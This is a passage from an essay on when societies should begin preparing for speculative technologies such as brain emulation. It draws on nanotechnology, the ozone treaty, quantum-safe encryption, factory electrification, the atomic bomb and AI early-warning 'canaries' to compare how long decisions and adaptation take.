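Nordmann also objected when advocates shifted the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that it was a big assumption that human-level AI would be absent in 2050, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann replied that a lack of proof against something is a poor reason to take it seriously. Sandberg's argument to doubters leaves open whether emulation will become possible, though it may look similar to Bostrom's, because people who monitor emulation are checking exactly that. Someone who drafts an inheritance code for copies has skipped that question and is already dealing with the consequences.

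One of Nordmann's own examples has had time to mature. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, paralysed patients could communicate through a brain interface at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits, or five letters, about four years later. If progress continued at a similar rate, the minutes suggested, they might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that spelling by concentration was not a first step towards transmitting thoughts. In 2023, teams at Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco, turned patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, a little under half the pace of conversation. The forecast date was too early, but ethicists who took the forecast seriously in 2006 would not have wasted their time. Nordmann's distinction also holds up, because these devices decode the movements a patient is trying to make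 rather than thoughts.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered him in 2008. She argued that a rule against unduly speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important work in ethics. In her view, attention should go where it does the most good, whether the subject is present or future, likely or unlikely. Even by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, preparing for an improbable harm is worthwhile if the harm is severe enough.

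Climate change gives her some support. Nordmann praised the public for first establishing that warming was real and then looking for ways to stop it, and remarked that nobody was calling for ethical debate about life in a world under water. In 2023 Australia and Tuvalu signed a treaty that offers Tuvaluans a way to settle in Australia and recognises that their state will continue despite rising seas. Its negotiators had to answer the kind of question he had thought premature. But they had strong physical evidence that the sea would rise, and no comparable evidence exists for emulation.

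Roache's rule is hard to apply, because the value of attending to a remote technology depends on the probabilities in dispute. It is easier to ask what speculation can be used for. Armin Grunwald accepts it as philosophy, provided that people make clear how much they know, but denies that it is applied ethics. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School argues that idealised technologies can yield theoretical knowledge but no practical recommendations. By that standard, philosophers may usefully ask now whether a copy inherits the original's promises, but officials should wait to write licensing rules until they know what technology the rules would cover.

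Having a few ethicists follow brain emulation also diverts little attention from other work, because the field is tiny.

### Anticipation and resilience

People can get better at dealing with danger even when they cannot tell which danger is coming. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, which is predicting and preventing harms before they happen, from resilience, which is the capacity to cope with unexpected harms once they appear and to learn from them.

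Wildavsky thought anticipation was right when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. A city on a flood plain with good river records should build a levee. When people can do neither, he favoured resilience, and when they can do only one, mostly resilience with a little anticipation. A city that knows an earthquake will come some day, but not when or where, does better with trained rescuers, spare hospital beds and money in reserve.

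He reasoned that trying to prevent every imaginable harm uses up resources that people will need for the harm that arrives, and blocks the small trials through which they learn. He gave the example of jogging. A run briefly raises the risk of a heart attack, but regular running lowers it overall, so banning every risky activity would make people less safe. Wealth also matters, because a rich society has more resources to recover with.

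An invented example shows where this reasoning holds. Twenty dangers are possible, and exactly one will occur. Each costs $1 billion to prevent. A general emergency service costs $4 billion and, if the damage can be repaired, reduces it from $10 billion to $3 billion.

| Situation | Total cost with prevention | Total cost with the emergency service |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows which danger will strike | $20 billion | $7 billion |
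| Everybody knows which danger will strike | $1 billion | $7 billion |
| Nobody knows, and no one can repair the $10 billion damage | $20 billion | $14 billion |
| Nobody knows, and no one can repair damage of $1,000 billion | $20 billion | $1,004 billion |

Irreversible harm does not by itself justify preventing everything. In the third row, the cheapest course is to do nothing and lose $10 billion. Prevention is the best choice in the last row because the harm is both irreversible and very large. But if the danger that strikes is not among the twenty on the list, the city spends $20 billion and still suffers the damage.

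"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, recommends resilience for AI in general. Advocates of resilience can answer that small trials keep mistakes small. This works well for a new drug, which doctors can test on a few volunteers. It works less well for anything that copies itself or that thieves can copy, because one failed trial may spread everywhere. Emulation therefore calls for resilience to some harms and prevention of others. Courts, insurers and unemployment funds can deal with disputed contracts and lost jobs after they appear, but the theft of a person's emulation needs to be prevented because compensation can't retrieve the copies.

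Resilience also takes time to build. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, researchers designed a vaccine within days, and British regulators authorised the first messenger RNA vaccine that December. This speed was possible because other researchers had spent decades studying messenger RNA and related viruses, without knowing which virus would come. Their general preparation shortened the disaster but did not prevent it. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

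### Molecular nanotechnology since 1986

Molecular nanotechnology lets us compare these views over forty years. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", programmable machines that would position reactive molecules to build objects, including more assemblers, atom by atom. He wrote that they could bring cheap goods and new medicine. He also warned that a government could use them to build weapons of unprecedented power, and that self-copying machines might escape and consume the living world, a danger that became known as "grey goo".

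Drexler wanted preparation to begin at once. He proposed sealed laboratories for the first experiments, assemblers with built-in limits, and defensive systems. He also proposed some general preparation, including public forums where experts would settle disputed technical facts, and hypertext publishing that would let critics attach corrections to a claim. In the same year he helped found the Foresight Institute, a charity meant to prepare society for the technology.

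Foresight's most specific product was a set of safety guidelines. Participants at a 1999 workshop in California drafted them, and Foresight published them in 2000 and revised them in 2006. Under the guidelines, developers should not build a replicator that can copy itself in an uncontrolled natural environment. Any replicator should depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, and developers should prevent it from evolving and make it traceable.

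By then the likely form of the technology had changed. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that molecular manufacturing did not need free-moving replicators. They argued that a compact factory with fixed machinery would be more efficient and could not accidentally replicate out of control. The guidelines had focused on a machine that Drexler, the technology's best-known advocate, no longer expected anyone to need. This is a plain case of what Ord calls nearsightedness. But the same early thinking had also shown, with few resources, that a frightening scenario was avoidable.

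Scientists still disagreed about whether assemblers could work at all. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that mechanical "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would eventually achieve, and recommended funding research that would lead to experimental demonstrations.

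Chemists have since made simple molecular machines, and biologists can design new proteins and fold DNA into chosen shapes. No laboratory has announced a general-purpose assembler. Nordmann singled out the Center's claim that molecular manufacturing might be achievable within 20 to 50 years and that people must therefore prepare for global abundance. The early end of that range is 2027. *Against nanoethics*, a blog post on his argument, applied it to molecular nanotechnology, where people began by discussing what would follow if the technology were possible and soon assumed that it was.

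Meanwhile, ordinary nanotechnology arrived as powders, coatings and fibres. Manufacturers put nanoparticles of titanium dioxide and zinc oxide into sunscreens. In 2008, toxicologists found that long carbon nanotubes could injure mice much as asbestos does. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended in 2004 that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, and since 2013 the European Union has required cosmetics makers to label nano-sized ingredients. Toxicologists and chemical regulators did most of this work, and Foresight's rules for replicators did not help them. Nordmann's complaint that assemblers overshadowed new materials has some force, but regulators still acted on the materials.

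Preparing for assemblers cost little money. Foresight was a small charity, while US federal spending on nanotechnology of all kinds passed $1 billion a year in the mid-2000s. The harm to reputation was probably greater. Grey goo became the best-known idea in the field, and many scientists who wanted funding for materials and chemistry kept their distance from Drexler's programme. In 2004 he told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". The harm to reputation resembles the damage Hanson fears from false alarms, though Drexler's critics also had technical objections that a quieter campaign would not have removed.

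Some of the preparation may have been useful in other fields. In 2015 two groups of biologists engineered bacteria that die without an artificial amino acid, the same safeguard as Foresight's "vitamin". Foresight doesn't deserve the credit, because geneticists had been weakening laboratory bacteria for safety since the 1970s and the guidelines borrowed from their experience. The people and the organisation adapted better than the guidelines did. Drexler went on to study AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Foresight now supports work on AI safety and neurotechnology and held a workshop on whole brain emulation in 2023.

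People who chose in 1986 to wait before preparing for molecular manufacturing have so far lost nothing, because the technology has not arrived. But the slow work of adapting to it also remains undone. No treaty covers molecular manufacturing, and no country has inspectors trained to recognise it. If a laboratory announced a working assembler tomorrow, regulators would start with a short set of design rules and chemical safety laws written for powders.

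## How long societies take to adapt

How far behind those regulators would be depends on how long adaptation takes. The earlier example in favor of starting early assumed 15 years, but waiting would have been safe if adaptation took only 3. We know the dates of three past changes well enough to check this assumption, and in each case we can separate the decision delay, before people began in earnest, from the adaptation time that followed.

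### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Manufacturers had put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of long-lived gases, into refrigerators and spray cans since the 1930s. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that these gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer shields people from much of the radiation that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland based their argument on chemistry and had no measurements showing that ozone had been lost.

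The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. The pressure then eased between 1979 and 1984, as the US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and DuPont, the largest producer, wound down its search for substitutes. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which recognised ozone depletion as a global problem (WMO (2025)) but did not require anyone to cut production.

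Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their Halley station was thinning sharply every spring. In the satellite record in NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*, the lowest reading over Antarctica fell from 194 Dobson units, the usual measure of the ozone overhead, in 1979 to 124 in 1985. DuPont resumed its search for substitutes in 1986. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the hypothesis.

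The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first required countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest of the world. Trade rules and money for poorer countries helped to bring every state into the treaty. Adaptation therefore took about 9 years in rich countries and 23 worldwide. These figures are slightly too low, because makers of spray cans had already switched and DuPont could return to some of its early research.

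The work isn't finished either. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reported that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. They had also just agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029 to help developing countries phase out the rest and cut hydrofluorocarbons. Manufacturers had introduced hydrofluorocarbons as replacements that spare the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons peaked only in 2023, 36 years after the treaty.

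The atmosphere has responded more slowly than industry. In 2022, the UN's scientific panel projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by only about a third since their peak around 2000, and IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) notes that old insulation and landfills still contain the banned chemicals.

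More recent estimates put recovery somewhat later. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts the recovery of the Antarctic hole in the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research in which emissions from chemicals used as industrial raw materials, together with space debris, delay global recovery by up to a decade. The panel's next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to long-term recovery. Unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years, as NOAA (2026) reported, only a year after one of the smallest since 1992.

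These later decades do not count as adaptation time, because people would have to wait through them however quickly factories changed. But they are part of the harm the delay caused, since much of the gas that people released between 1974 and 1987 is still in the air.

### Encryption against quantum computers

Computers on the internet mostly agree on secret keys using methods that are safe only because ordinary computers would take far too long to do certain calculations, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could do these calculations quickly, though nobody had such a machine then or has announced one since.

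The US standards agency, NIST, issued its formal call for replacement methods in December 2016, 22 years after Shor's result, and published the first three standards in August 2024. Cryptographers spent much of the time between trying to break the candidates, and extra funding does little to speed up that work. In 2022, two researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, after it had survived almost five years in the competition. A government that had installed SIKE in 2019 to save time would have had to replace its encryption a second time.

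Installing the new methods takes even longer. Most of the official timetables published between 2022 and 2025 end in 2035. The US government has set that target for its own systems, and British guidance uses the same date, with intermediate steps in 2028 and 2031. Australia wants its agencies to stop using the old methods by the end of 2030. If the 2035 date holds, adaptation will have taken 19 years from NIST's call.

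The easier task of replacing SHA-1, a function that computers use to check that nobody has altered a file, suggests that this isn't unusually slow. Researchers published an attack on SHA-1 in 2005, when better functions already existed, but NIST gave federal agencies until the end of 2030 to remove it completely.

How fast quantum-safe encryption spreads depends on who controls the equipment. A few companies make most browsers and can update them quickly. By late 2025 Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, reported that more than half of the traffic from its human visitors used quantum-safe key exchange. Replacing the chip in a satellite or a water company's pumps is harder.

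Organisations can be late long before anyone builds the machine, because a spy can copy encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer exists. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, expressed this as a simple rule. Let *X* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* the number of years needed to migrate, and *Z* the number of years until the machine arrives. There is a problem if

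*X* + *Y* > *Z*.

If the migration takes *Y* years, the last message sent under the old system must stay secret for *X* years after that. Mosca's rule is the earlier timing condition plus a term for harm that continues after the migration.

Suppose that a hospital starts migrating in 2026 and finishes in 2035, so that *Y* is 9.

| Data | *X* | *X* + *Y* | If the machine arrives in 2041 (*Z* = 15) | If it arrives in 2034 (*Z* = 8) |
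|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time login code | 0 | 9 | 6 years to spare | 1 year too late |
| Confidential merger plan | 5 | 14 | 1 year to spare | 6 years too late |
| Patient's medical record | 30 | 39 | 24 years too late | 31 years too late |

Even an overnight migration would come too late for the hospital's medical record. A record sent in 2026 must stay secret until 2056, and a quantum computer built in 2041 would expose it for the last 15 of those years. To protect every such record from that computer, the hospital would have had to finish migrating by 2011, five years before NIST's call.

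Nobody knows *Z*, and estimates of how large a quantum computer would need to be have fallen sharply. In 2012 physicists estimated that breaking a typical key for RSA, a widely used encryption method, would take about a billion qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå reduced this to 20 million qubits running for eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. He assumed the same quality of hardware as in 2019, so the reduction came from better methods of calculation and error correction. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break elliptic-curve encryption, another common kind, within minutes.

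The same month, Google set 2029 as the target for completing its own migration, six years before most governments' deadline. An organisation that planned sensibly in 2019 may therefore be behind schedule even if it has kept to its plan. A warning time of 15 years can shrink to 8 during a migration.

### Electric motors and other general-purpose technologies

The ozone and encryption cases both involved removing something harmful or weak, but societies also have to reorganise around useful technologies. The economist Paul David described the best-known example, factory electrification, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his power station in Lower Manhattan in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half some twenty years later and roughly four fifths by 1929.

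In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power down to every machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Workers could stop one machine without stopping a whole row, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a light single-storey building. But this meant putting up new factories while the old ones still made money, and finding architects and engineers who knew how to design them, so owners had good reasons to wait. David linked about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity during the 1920s to the spread of motors for individual machines.

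The boundary between delay and adaptation is approximate because thousands of owners decided separately. If adaptation began in earnest around 1899, the delay lasted 17 years and adaptation took about 30.

| Change | Early indicator | Work begins in earnest | Work largely done | Decision delay | Adaptation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending CFCs in rich countries | 1974 | 1987 | 1996 | 13 years | 9 years |
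| Ending CFCs worldwide | 1974 | 1987 | 2010 | 13 years | 23 years |
| Quantum-safe encryption | 1994 | 2016 | 2035 (planned) | 22 years | 19 years |
| Electric drive in US factories | 1882 | 1899 | 1929 | 17 years | 30 years |

The assumed 15 years falls within this range, and 3 years is far outside it. Sandberg's "decades" fairly describes every row except the first, where a few chemical companies made nearly all of the product. But people may have taken longer than they needed. Few factory owners were in a hurry, and governments chose 2035 partly because they thought they had until then. Three well-known slow changes are also not a random sample. The delays are almost as striking as the adaptation times, and a government could shorten them without training any inspectors.

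In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied a much larger sample of 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. They estimated how many years after its invention each technology reached each country. Records seldom give the date of first use, so they inferred it from later figures, such as the number of telephones or the tonnage of steamships. Use of a new technology typically grows fast at first and then more slowly, which makes a graph of use over time bend. More intensive use raises the whole curve, while a later start shifts it to the right, so the bend in the curve shows roughly how long ago the country began.

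The average adoption lag was 45 years, though it was shorter for newer technologies. Later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. Because the average includes poor countries and nineteenth-century inventions, it is a poor guide to how fast a leading country would adopt something new today.

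A slow spread gives people longer to adapt, so the 45 years do not necessarily support Sandberg. American insurers, engineers and architects took 15 years to agree on a national electrical safety code, but they finished in 1897, when hardly any factory machinery ran on electricity and most of the wiring had yet to be installed.

A slow spread limits how much a technology is used before safety rules exist, but it can also delay the rules, because judges and inspectors have fewer cases to learn from. Suppose, as an invented example, that use of a technology grows evenly from nothing to its full extent over 40 years, and that safety rules take 15 years. Average use during those 15 years is just under 19 percent, so use before the rules exist equals 2.8 years of use at full extent. If the technology spreads in 5 years instead, the total is 12.5 years. But if the lack of cases means the rules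 take 30 years, the slow technology's total rises to 11.3 years, nearly as much as the fast one's.

Slow adaptation is most dangerous when a technology spreads quickly. Emulations could spread quickly because each new copy would need a computer but no new factory.

### When events move faster than the people in charge

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a 2018 paper about ever faster computing, Sandberg argues that an organisation is unlikely to cope with a problem that develops faster than the organisation can notice it, understand it and react. He gives the example of an empire with a rebellious province. If it takes a year in total for news of the revolt to reach the emperor and for his army to reach the province, but the rebels need only six months to fortify their towns, the emperor has lost before his soldiers arrive, unless he has already given a local governor command of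 some troops.

Control can also fail abruptly. If someone steering a boat reacts too late, they turn the wheel too far, and the boat swings from side to side. With a longer delay, the steering can do more harm than good.

Sandberg notes that societies normally have layers that change at different speeds, with a slow constitution beneath faster laws, policies and fashions. People lose control when one layer can no longer keep up with another. He suggests that this contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, because regulators did not understand the new products that banks were selling. An emulation could create a much wider gap. If a copied mind ran a hundred times faster than a person, it would do a year's work in less than four days, and it would experience 500 years between reviews of a law that parliament reviewed every five years.

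Some oversight can run at machine speed. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Sandberg warns that they catch only the events their designers described in advance and may make people feel safer than they are. Governments can also slow the technology, for instance by requiring a short delay on every trade, or they can fund protective technologies so that these mature before the dangerous ones. Sandberg thinks people can still carry out actions they planned beforehand, which he calls "cached" actions, when events move quickly but not instantly.

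The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how quickly any institution reacts, so we can't use it to estimate whether adaptation takes five years or fifty. Slow institutions do control some very fast systems well. For example, protective switches on a power grid act in a fraction of a second, under standards that committees revise every few years. This works because engineers have studied short circuits for more than a century and know what to look for, but nobody would have that experience with the first emulations.

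### Why some adaptation is fast

Governments sometimes act within weeks. On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons 26 days later. Its members agreed almost unanimously and only had to amend a law that police already enforced. A national gun register took far longer because it needed software, staff and the cooperation of every licensed owner. It opened in 2023, and owners have until August 2028, more than nine years after the attack, to enter their weapons.

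Earlier research on messenger RNA let scientists design a Covid-19 vaccine quickly, but trials and manufacturing usually take years. The mumps vaccine, previously the fastest to be developed, took about four years in the 1960s. A company normally finishes one stage of testing before it pays for the next, and builds its production lines last. In 2020 governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could overlap the stages of testing and build production lines at the same time. If a vaccine had failed, the money would have been lost. Distribution was slower, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

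The millennium bug is a closer parallel to encryption. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Programmers had known about this for decades, yet organisations did most of the repairs in the last three or four years, at a cost of several hundred billion dollars, and largely finished on time. Everyone knew the exact deadline, and each company could repair its own programs without waiting for a new invention. Migrating to quantum-safe encryption is a similarly broad job, but it has no fixed deadline.

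Britain's Coronavirus Act shows that some of this speed can take little preparation. Ministers introduced the bill on 19 March 2020 and it became law six days later, although it ran to more than 300 pages. Officials had a draft to work from because a pandemic exercise in 2016 had led them to prepare a bill for an influenza outbreak. That draft was a cached action in Sandberg's sense. It was written for a different virus, but most of its provisions, such as those for registering deaths and bringing retired nurses back to work, were still needed. A few lawyers could draft a similar bill on copied people at little cost, but training judges and inspectors to apply it would still take years.

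## Whether a new technology gives usable warning

Governments will have those years only if they get a usable warning or begin without one. A usable warning must come early enough to cover both the decision delay and the adaptation time. People must also be able to tell it apart from the many developments that lead nowhere, and those who can act must take it seriously enough to do so.

A little arithmetic shows how much noise matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that informed people give a technology a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years, and then a laboratory announces a breakthrough. If such announcements precede 80 percent of the technologies that arrive, but laboratories also make them about 20 percent of those that don't, the chance rises to

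(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31 percent.

If laboratories make similar announcements about 60 percent of the technologies that never arrive, the chance rises only to about 13 percent, which few ministers would consider high enough to discuss.

### The twelve years before the atomic bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked to atoms as a source of power was talking "moonshine". He had reason to think so, because physicists split atoms by firing particles at them, nearly all the particles missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released.

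Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a way round the problem. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the first reaction would cause two more, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings there would be about 10^24 reactions, roughly one for each atom in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know which element would work, and the ones he tried, such as beryllium and indium, didn't.

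In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and physicists around the world were repeating the experiment within weeks. By April 1939 teams in Paris and New York had published evidence that splitting the nucleus also released spare neutrons, as Szilard's idea required.

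| Date | Event | What an attentive observer could know | Time until Hiroshima (August 1945) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Rutherford's speech and Szilard's idea | Leading physicists doubt atomic power; Szilard and a few others know that a chain reaction would work if a suitable element exists | 11 years 11 months |
| December 1938 | Discovery of fission | Uranium can split and release energy, but perhaps only one atom at a time | 6 years 8 months |
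| April 1939 | Published evidence of spare neutrons | A chain reaction is plausible, but a bomb might need tons of uranium | 6 years 4 months |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculate that about a kilogram of one form of uranium might be enough | Insiders know that an aircraft could carry a bomb; outsiders learn nothing | 5 years 5 months |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team runs the first reactor, in Chicago | Insiders know that a chain reaction works; outsiders learn nothing | 2 years 8 months |

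In 1933 there was plenty of time to prepare, but almost nothing distinguished Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction from other speculation, such as the atomic bombs in H. G. Wells's 1914 novel. By April 1939 the evidence was good and public, but the time left was shorter than the adaptation times for CFCs, encryption or electric motors.

In 1939, experts could read the evidence about nuclear chain reactions in opposite ways. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), notes that Fermi was 90 percent confident that year that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Szilard later recalled that, in the same conversation, Fermi called the possibility remote, meaning about 10 percent, and the physicist Isidor Rabi answered that 10 percent is not remote when people may die of it. Fermi still had doubts, but he did the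 experiments.

How much warning people had also depended on how closely they were watching. In 1940 American physicists agreed to stop publishing on fission, so public signs of progress became scarce just as the evidence known to insiders grew stronger. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that the articles had disappeared from the journals, guessed why and wrote to Stalin. Most other people first heard of the bomb when it was used on Hiroshima.

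War probably shortened the time between the discovery of fission and the atomic bomb, so the discovery gave less warning than it would have in peacetime. The US government set up a committee in October 1939 and gave it $6,000 for experiments. It did not begin a full-scale programme until 1942, after which it spent the equivalent of about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

### How often technologies jump ahead

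One case can't show whether such short warning is normal. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for other sudden advances in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last revised in 2020), which covers 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives.

These trends are not a random sample, because the researchers looked for technologies that might have advanced suddenly. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching for pictures of abrupt graphs, then kept the cases for which they could find data.

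The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it reached 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record was plainly outside it.

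The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 of the large ones were also robust. Those 14 came from ten events, because one invention can break several records. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight across it, and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Twelve of the trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one large and robust jump.

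*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) puts the average rate of large, sudden jumps at about 0.1 percent per trend per year, or about a 3 percent chance over thirty years for any one trend. The researchers searched for sudden advances, so the rate for ordinary trends could well be lower. But some trends cover thousands of years in which little happened, and nine of the ten jumps took place after 1800, so the average may be too low for modern technology. Large jumps therefore seem uncommon, but not so rare that planners can ignore them.

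Some individual results also depend heavily on the assumed trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ships to grow at a steady percentage rate, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if one fits a curve that was already bending sharply upwards. Grace has corrected many errors in the data and expects to find more, but she would be surprised if the list of ten events changed by more than three.

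The study measures jumps in performance, not whether people saw them coming. Londoners could watch the *Great Eastern* being built for years. The first intercontinental missile, tested in August 1957, cut the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, but Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it travels at about 7,000 knots or more, far faster than any aircraft of the time. Anyone who saw that rockets were gaining speed more quickly than planes could have worked out that the record would jump once a rocket had the range.

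Transatlantic flight followed a similar pattern. Aircraft improved for sixteen years before they could carry enough fuel to cross the ocean and beat ships, in 1919. The record for crossing the Atlantic showed none of this progress until then, but observers who tracked the range of aircraft had years of notice.

Nuclear weapons and superconductors gave less warning because both depended on new basic science. Over a thousand years, explosives had become about four times as powerful by weight, and then an early atomic bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Physicists had thought theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found one near that limit in an unexpected kind of ceramic, which gave about a year's warning before a related material worked above 90 kelvin in 1987.

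A jump can be an early sign of faster progress. In 15 of the 38 trends, the speed of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year after. Grace compared the jumps with the changes in speed quickly and says somebody should check the comparison, but it suggests that people should expect more fast progress after a surprising jump.

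### Choosing the signs in advance

The missile and aircraft cases show that it matters which measurement people follow. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to choose one. Miners used to take canaries underground because poisonous gas affected the birds before people. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted milestones in AI research that would give a similar early warning.

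Organisers first decide which event they want to foresee. They ask experts from several fields what would have to happen beforehand. Together, the experts draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to every other milestone that it would make possible or much easier. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows become the canaries, or early warning signs, because progress on them is likely to bring progress on many others. Somebody then has to monitor them. Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with harmful uses of language models and with progress towards AI that matches people at most tasks.

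Here is an invented example. A city wants early warning of robots that can build a house without human help, and its experts draw this map:

| Milestone | Leads directly to | Outgoing arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects on a cluttered site | Handling materials, crossing rubble, laying bricks, fitting pipes | 4 |
| Handle materials without breaking them | Laying bricks, fitting pipes | 2 |
| Cross rubble and climb stairs | Fitting pipes | 1 |
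| Lay bricks | Building a house | 1 |
| Fit pipes and wiring | Building a house | 1 |

Recognising objects is the canary, or early warning sign. The experts define a test for it that anyone can check, such as whether a robot can name 99 of 100 objects on a site it has never seen. Bricklaying is a weaker sign because it leads to few other capabilities on this map, though a film of a robot laying bricks might attract far more attention.

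The map's usefulness depends on what the experts know. If a company learns to print whole houses from concrete, bricklaying and pipe-fitting may not matter, and the city will have watched the wrong robots. A panel of physicists in 1933 would probably have left fission off their map because nobody knew that a heavy nucleus could split. But if the panel had included Szilard, they could have added the milestone he was looking for, an element that releases more neutrons than it absorbs. Reactors and bombs both depended on such an element, and its discovery in 1939 would have given warning six years before the first bomb.

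A well-connected milestone may still come too late to give usable warning. In 2020, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni suggested canaries for AI and argued that there was no reason to worry until they collapsed. A reply on an internet forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objected that this works only if there is ample time between the collapse and the arrival of human-level AI. The experts should therefore estimate that interval for each canary and compare it with the time needed to decide and adapt. If the city needs ten years to retrain its builders and object recognition would come only four years before the robots, the city has to find an earlier milestone by following the arrows back, or start retraining without waiting for a sign.

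### Whether a sign will make people act

Yudkowsky thinks that even early and well-chosen signs of advanced AI will fail to move people. He starts from an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. Only 10 percent did when they sat with two actors who looked unconcerned. When three real students sat together, nobody reported it in five groups out of eight. Yudkowsky concludes that people were afraid of looking foolish and took each other's calm faces as evidence that nothing was wrong.

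He argues that a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge. Everybody hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so anyone can leave without embarrassment. It works even though most alarms sound when there is no fire, which makes an alarm weaker evidence than smoke under a door. He expects plenty of signs before advanced AI arrives, but no event after which everyone agrees that it is time to act.

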